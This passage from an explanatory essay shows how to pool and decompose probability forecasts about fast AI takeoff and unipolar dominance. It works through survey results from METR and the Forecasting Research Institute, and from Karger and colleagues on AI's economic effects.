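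The second method treats a fast takeoff as evidence that the forecaster who expected it understands AI better, so it shifts the weights from one half each to 8/9 and 1/9. This is right if that forecaster has a better model of AI progress in general, because their views on dominance then deserve more weight too. But if that forecaster knows about chips and the other knows about geopolitics, a correct guess about takeoff is little evidence of who is right about dominance, and 60% is the better answer.

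Multiplying averages is wrong on either view. The average chance of fast takeoff (45%) times the average conditional estimate (60%) is 27%, ten points below the true average for "fast and unipolar". So if a site publishes only the average probability of a condition and the average probability of an outcome given that condition, readers can't calculate the crowd's average probability that both happen. For the same reason, the four-point gap in the LessWrong answers could arise even if the same people had answered all four questions and each person's answers were coherent.

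### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Linear pooling averages people's probabilities. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric average of their probabilities for each possible case, then divides each average by the total so that the cases add up to 100%. The results for the two forecasters above, using three cases (fast and unipolar, fast and multipolar, not fast), are as follows.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
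|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 80% | 10% | 45% | 34% |
| Unipolar, given fast takeoff | 90% | 30% | 83% | 66% |

Logarithmic pooling preserves conditioning, so it gives 66% whether we combine the two conditional estimates directly or pool all the beliefs first and then assume a fast takeoff. We can therefore pool estimates "given fast takeoff" without knowing how likely each person thinks a fast takeoff is, as long as everyone uses the same condition.

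Linear pooling instead averages the forecasters' probabilities for each event, so fast takeoff gets 45% however finely we divide the cases. With logarithmic pooling, the result depends on how we divide them. Fast takeoff gets 40% if we list only "fast" and "not fast", but 34% if we split the fast case in two.

Linear pooling can also create a correlation that none of the forecasters believes in. Suppose one forecaster gives fast takeoff 80% and a unipolar outcome 70%, another gives them 10% and 20%, and both think takeoff speed has no effect on whether the outcome is unipolar. The linear pool gives a unipolar outcome a 64% chance after a fast takeoff and 29% otherwise. Someone who saw only these figures would conclude that the panel considers speed important. Logarithmic pooling over the four combinations of speed and outcome gives 43% in both cases, which preserves the shared belief that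 speed is irrelevant.

The drawback of logarithmic pooling is that it gives extreme answers a great deal of influence. If nine of ten people give a unipolar outcome 50% and the tenth gives it 0.1%, the linear pool is 45% and the logarithmic pool is 33%. If the tenth person says exactly 0%, the linear pool is still 45% but the logarithmic pool is zero, so one person who rules out dominance by definition could override everyone else.

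### Pooling estimates that have different conditions

Logarithmic pooling suits a panel whose members all answer the same conditional question. The published estimates of dominance are conditional on different assumptions, so pooling the raw figures, linearly or logarithmically, would not give the probability of any well-defined event.

For such a set, it is better to convert each estimate to an unconditional probability, using that forecaster's own weights, and then take a linear average. This works even when the sources divide the future into different cases, as they usually do. Bounds can be averaged too. If one forecaster's bounds are 18% and 88%, as in the first fast-takeoff example, and another person gives a flat 40%, the pooled result is between 29% and 64%. The pooled range is narrower only because the second person stated no uncertainty, and pooling doesn't supply the first forecaster's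 missing number.

All of this assumes that the estimates are about the same event. The two most extreme headline estimates, 17% and 75%, average 46%, but they rest on different definitions of dominance. If the essay behind the 17% also counted AI-run outcomes, its estimate could be anywhere from 17% to 75%, and its average with Anthis's 75% would be between 46% and 75%.

*Aggregating forecasts*, a forum post by someone who ran forecasting workshops, suggests that the best approach may be to examine why people disagree and try to move towards a shared view. The post treats formulas as a fallback for when that isn't possible, since explaining one's model to others is difficult and slow.

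## Studies of whether shared assumptions reduce disagreement

Pooling forecasts doesn't explain why they differ. One way to find out is to ask people for an overall probability, then ask again under a shared assumption. If their answers converge, they disagreed mainly about whether the assumption was true, and if they don't, they disagree about what would follow from it.

Two recent studies examined whether shared assumptions reduce disagreement on other questions about AI. Neither covered unipolar outcomes, so they provide no further estimate to convert. They show how much disagreement about AI can remain when people share an assumption, and the same arithmetic applies to dominance.

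### Splitting the gap between two forecasters

Suppose one forecaster gives fast takeoff a 70% chance, and a unipolar outcome an 80% chance if takeoff is fast and 30% if it is slow. Another gives 20%, 60% and 10% for the same three questions. Their overall estimates are 65% and 20%, a gap of 45 points. (All the unipolar figures in this section are invented.)

Let w be the chance of a fast takeoff, and f and s the chances of a unipolar outcome after a fast and a slow one. With Δ for the difference between the two forecasters and a bar for their average, the gap splits exactly into three parts:

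ΔP(U) = Δw × (average of f − s) + w̄ × Δf + (1 − w̄) × Δs

| Source of the gap | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast takeoff | 50 points × 50% | 25 points |
| Unipolar, given fast takeoff | 45% × 20 points | 9 points |
| Unipolar, given slow takeoff | 55% × 20 points | 11 points |
| Total | | 45 points |

If both forecasters learned that takeoff would be fast, their estimates would be 80% and 60%, 20 points apart. The other 25 points of their disagreement came from the different odds they gave on takeoff speed.

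The takeoff odds contribute so much because both forecasters think a fast takeoff raises the chance of dominance by 50 points. If the second forecaster instead gave dominance a 30% chance after a fast takeoff and 20% after a slow one, the overall gap would be 43 points, with 15 coming from the takeoff odds. News of a fast takeoff would then widen the gap to 50 points, because the forecasters disagree most about the chance of dominance after a fast takeoff.

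In this second case, the formula's 15 points are the average of two changes. The second forecaster's estimate would rise by five points if they adopted the first's 70% for fast takeoff, and the first's estimate would fall by 25 points if they adopted the second's 20%.

Two forecasters can also agree overall only because their disagreements cancel out. The two forecasters described earlier both arrive at 40%. The first gives fast takeoff a 50% chance and puts the chance of dominance at 70% if takeoff is fast and 10% if it is slow. The second gives fast takeoff a 10% chance and puts dominance at 40% either way. Compared with the second forecaster's estimate, the first's is 12 percentage points higher because of their different takeoff odds, nine points higher because of their different views of a fast takeoff, and 21 points lower because of their different views of a slow one.

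### Forecasts of faster AI progress

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked participants how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. They measured progress by "effective compute", which counts both more computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

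The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants also answered on the assumption that by 2027 AI would outperform human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects. Under that assumption, the median was 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concluded that seeing whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

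Nearly all of the movement came from the superforecasters. If one person held both of their median estimates, that person could give the research condition at most a 44% chance (8 divided by 18), since a higher chance would push the overall estimate above 8%. The experts may have shifted by only half a point because they were almost certain that AI would reach this level, or because they thought that reaching it would be weak evidence about acceleration.

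One shared assumption that didn't bring the groups together was that AI would beat people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day. Both groups considered this uninformative, since many participants expected it by 2027 anyway. On Metaculus' *When will a score of 1.5 be first reached in RE-bench* (2025), 13 forecasters gave a median date of March 2027 for a score slightly above the 1.4 that participants discussed in the pilot. If someone gives such a result a 90% chance and acceleration an 8% chance, learning that the result has happened can raise their estimate for acceleration to at most 8.9%.

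Another assumption was that a panel of experts would agree that AI can replace human researchers. Under this assumption, the pilot's experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

In METR's measurements of May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, still far less than a month. If the pilot's answers are a guide, a clear success at month-long projects would change superforecasters' forecasts much more than experts'.

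#### Agreement on speed but not on consequences

The pilot also covered four extreme events chosen as signs of rapid growth or instability, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap between the experts and the superforecasters, because both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions. If both estimates doubled, for example, the experts' would rise from 18% to 36% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 1%. The experts' estimate would still be 36 times as high, but the gap would grow from 17.5 to 35 percentage points.

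If we again treat the medians as individual beliefs, the formula for splitting a gap shows that little of this gap comes from different odds of acceleration. An expert who gives the event an 18% chance overall, and acceleration a 20% chance, can give the event at most a 90% chance if acceleration happens. For a superforecaster at 0.5% overall, with an 8% chance of acceleration, the limit is about 6%. Even at those limits, the 12-point difference over acceleration accounts for less than six of the 17.5 points between their overall estimates. If acceleration only doubles the risk, it accounts for between one and two points.

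However, the two groups may not have imagined the same acceleration. According to METR, experts generally took a threefold speed-up to imply AGI, while superforecasters were split. Some of the remaining gap could therefore come from different views of what AI would be able to do. The superforecasters also cited technical and physical barriers, and expected people to intervene.

The sample is too small for firm conclusions, and METR describes the results as only suggestive. Answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two participants could have changed a median substantially. The experts were also not a representative sample of AI researchers. However, the split between the two groups resembles the one in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study run in spring 2023 in which nine of the 11 participants in the sceptical group were superforecasters.

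### Forecasts of the economy under three scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, ran a much larger survey between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who took eight hours on average. Participants forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first without assuming anything about AI progress, and then assuming that it would be slow, moderate or rapid by 2030. LEAP uses the same scenarios. Participants also estimated the probability of each scenario. The average economist gave rapid progress 14%, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%.

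The survey's closest question to concentration of power was about wealth. The median economist expected the richest tenth of households to own 75% of US wealth in 2050, or 80% if AI progress is rapid. That tenth includes millions of households, so even a much higher share would not imply that one actor could impose its will on the rest.

A simple measure of disagreement about growth is the width of the middle half of the answers, which the table gives in percentage points of annual growth over the five years to 2030.

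| Group | No assumption | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| AI industry and policy professionals | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Superforecasters | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Economists disagree slightly less when they assume slow progress, but members of every group disagree more when they assume rapid progress. Most of this disagreement doesn't show up in the overall forecasts because participants give the rapid scenario so little weight.

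#### Working out a forecast that nobody gave

To measure uncertainty as well as disagreement, Karger and colleagues asked for low, middle and high forecasts (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles), but only for the rapid scenario and for the forecast with no assumption. They combined slow and moderate progress into one case and worked out each person's beliefs about it by subtraction.

For growth, they fitted a bell curve to each set of three answers. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation with no assumption, μ_R and σ_R the same for rapid progress, and p the person's probability of rapid progress. The law of total probability then fixes the mean and variance of the combined case:

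μ_S = (μ − pμ_R) ÷ (1 − p)

σ_S² = [σ² − pσ_R² − p(μ_R − μ)² ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ (1 − p)

An economist whose growth forecasts to 2030 match the published medians would expect growth of 2.5% a year with no assumption about progress (range 1.0% to 4.0%) and 3.3% given rapid progress (range 1.2% to 5.5%). The standard deviations are about 1.2 and 1.7 points. If this economist assigns rapid progress a 14% chance, the formulas give a mean of 2.4% and a standard deviation of 1.0 points for the combined case.

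If the economist keeps these forecasts but gives rapid progress a 40% chance, the variance for the combined case comes out negative, which is impossible. Rapid progress alone would produce more uncertainty than the overall range of 1.0% to 4.0% allows. With these forecasts, the contradiction appears at any probability of rapid progress above about 36%.

According to the study's main text, 11% to 21% of economists' answers have this problem, depending on the question and the year. An appendix table gives lower figures, between 6% and 16%. For the general public, the share reached 42% on one question. Karger and colleagues say that the person's beliefs may contradict one another or that the fitted curve may be the wrong shape. For example, an economist who expects rapid AI progress to bring either ordinary or explosive growth has beliefs that no bell curve fits well.

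The researchers excluded answers that produced a negative variance instead of repairing them. This may have biased the result. A high probability of rapid progress is one cause of negative variance, so the exclusions could have removed some of the people who most expect rapid progress, and with them some of the disagreement about how fast AI will advance.

#### Four sources of variance

Karger and colleagues used these curves to split the total variance of the forecasts into four parts. The total is the variance of an outcome drawn by picking a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then a value from that forecaster's curve. It comes from each forecaster's uncertainty about what a scenario would bring, disagreement between forecasters about this, each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and disagreement about the odds of each scenario. The table gives the shares for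 economists.

| Forecast | Unsure about effects | Disagree about effects | Unsure about scenario | Disagree about scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, 2030 | 80.1% | 13.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
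| Wealth of the richest tenth, 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

For growth to 2030, disagreement about effects is about 50 times as large as disagreement about the scenario. The pattern is similar in every group. Among AI industry and policy professionals, disagreement about effects accounts for 62% of the variance for labour force participation in 2050, while disagreement about the scenario accounts for 0.7%.

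The method doesn't guarantee this result. In an example in the appendix, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth with it and 2% without it. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth with it and 2.4% without it. Disagreement about the scenario's probability contributes 11% of the variance, and disagreement about effects contributes 3%.

The difference comes from how large an effect the people surveyed expect rapid progress to have. The last column of the table equals the variance in their odds of rapid progress, multiplied by the square of the average effect they expect. For growth to 2030, the published shares imply an average effect of about one percentage point. If the effect were five points and nothing else changed, disagreement about the scenario would make up about a third of the total, instead of 2%. The small shares in the last column are therefore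 compatible with wide disagreement among economists about AI progress, and the middle half of their estimates of the chance of slow progress runs from 17% to 60%.

Most of that disagreement is about whether progress will be slow or moderate, and the analysis treats those as one case. If one economist thinks slow progress is more likely and another thinks moderate progress is, any resulting difference in their growth forecasts counts as disagreement about effects. This probably doesn't change the conclusion. The median economist expects 2.0% growth with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, so moving 43 percentage points of probability from one to the other changes the growth forecast by only about 0.3 percentage points.

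### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues present their result as evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On that view, forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI capabilities will advance, and much less over how quickly businesses will adopt AI or how well it can replace human work.

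*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 published forecasts that give this view some support. Two come from models in which AI eventually automates everything, and in these AI adds 18 and 30 percentage points to annual growth. In the other 12, it adds at most 2.8 points. The lowest forecast, 0.07 points, is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who assumes that AI will affect only 4.6% of work tasks within ten years.

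But the same collection also contains other kinds of disagreement. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's framework, read the evidence on its inputs differently and got 0.68 points, nearly ten times his estimate. Those inputs include the share of tasks that firms can profitably automate and how much money they save by doing so, which depend on economics as well as on AI. Published models may also differ from what their makers believe. Ege Erdil, lead author of the model that adds 30 points, does not expect such growth in the US over the next ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) offers a third explanation, tracing a similar spread to three assumptions that it describes as already testable.

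Participants in the survey gave their own forecasts, which avoids the problem of models that nobody quite believes. Their written reasons also fit the survey's conclusion, since economists mostly cited historical growth rates, slow adoption, demographics and policy. In LEAP's February 2026 survey, the median economist put the chance of rapid progress at 20% rather than 10%, yet still forecast 2.5% growth to 2030. The two samples differ, so this is only weak evidence that the probability economists assign to rapid progress hardly affects their growth forecasts.

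#### How much a scenario fixes

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people may imagine different AI when given the same scenario, because each scenario combines research, coding, robotics and other abilities. One may also expect progress far beyond the threshold for "rapid" while the other expects progress that barely reaches it. In both cases, the method would count a disagreement about capability as one about effects. They think the problem is small, because participants who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They also mention that the survey's prominent display of historical data may have anchored the forecasts, and that their sample may lack people with the most extreme views.

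The 2050 forecasts have a further weakness, because the scenarios fix what AI can do in 2030 but leave the next 20 years open. Two economists who agree on every detail of AI in 2030 may still disagree about how much it will improve by 2050, and the method counts this too as disagreement about effects. This could explain part of the rise from 11.6% to 39.7% in the table's figures for labour force participation.

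Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, finds the survey's forecasts hard to understand. The rapid scenario seems close to the draft's own definition of AGI, a system that can do every task a person can, including physical ones through a robot. Yet the experts expected it to add only about 1.5 points to annual growth. To show why this is puzzling, Cunningham puts AGI into a standard model in which labour receives two thirds of income:

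output = A × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

If AI systems can replace workers perfectly and their number doubles every year, the effective labour force soon doubles every year too. The draft says that output would rise by a third a year, but the formula gives 59%, even if capital and technology (A) stay constant. Slow adoption wouldn't prevent an explosion. If potential output doubles every year, it is 32 times as high after five years. Closing 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output in a year would then roughly double the economy.

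Cunningham argues that the risk of AGI wrecking the economy doesn't explain why the experts' middle forecasts are modest. If it did, their low forecasts would be lower when they assume rapid progress than when they make no assumption, but they are higher. Among economists, the median low forecast for growth to 2030 is 1.2% with rapid progress and 1.0% with no assumption.

Another reply is that some tasks will remain bottlenecks. Cunningham says a world with such bottlenecks doesn't have AGI yet. But in the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, not all. An economist who expects the remaining tasks to hold back growth could accept Cunningham's model and still forecast 3.5%. That economist and Cunningham would disagree about what AI can do, but in the survey this would appear as a disagreement about economics. Cunningham is unsure how much of the dispute comes from different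 definitions of AGI.

The survey seems to provide stronger evidence about what divides the economists who took part, while Cunningham seems to provide stronger evidence about what separates ordinary growth forecasts from explosive ones. Later events haven't settled the matter. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a statement warning that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, but an economist could agree with the whole statement and still give rapid progress a 14% chance.

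### Measuring disagreement about dominance

The survey found that uncertainty far outweighs disagreement, but its method could give a false impression if applied to unipolar outcomes. The first pair of forecasters above gave estimates of 65% and 20%, which average 42.5%. A yes-or-no event with that probability has a variance of 0.425 × 0.575, or 0.244. The variance between the two estimates is only 0.051, about a fifth of the total. By this measure, individual uncertainty accounts for nearly 80% of the variance, even though the forecasters are 45 points apart.

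The share of the disagreement attributed to takeoff speed also depends on the method. The direct split attributes 25 of the 45 points, or 56%, to the takeoff odds. The survey's method would attribute 75% of the disagreement between the same two people to them, largely because it uses squared differences, which give the biggest gaps more weight. Percentages from the two methods therefore can't be compared with each other.

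To apply either method to dominance, researchers would need at least three numbers from each person: the chance of a fast takeoff and the chance of a unipolar outcome after each kind of takeoff. Asking for the overall chance as well would reveal contradictions. Asking about slow takeoff directly would avoid working it out by subtraction. Researchers would also need to define the condition precisely enough that everyone who accepts it pictures the same world.
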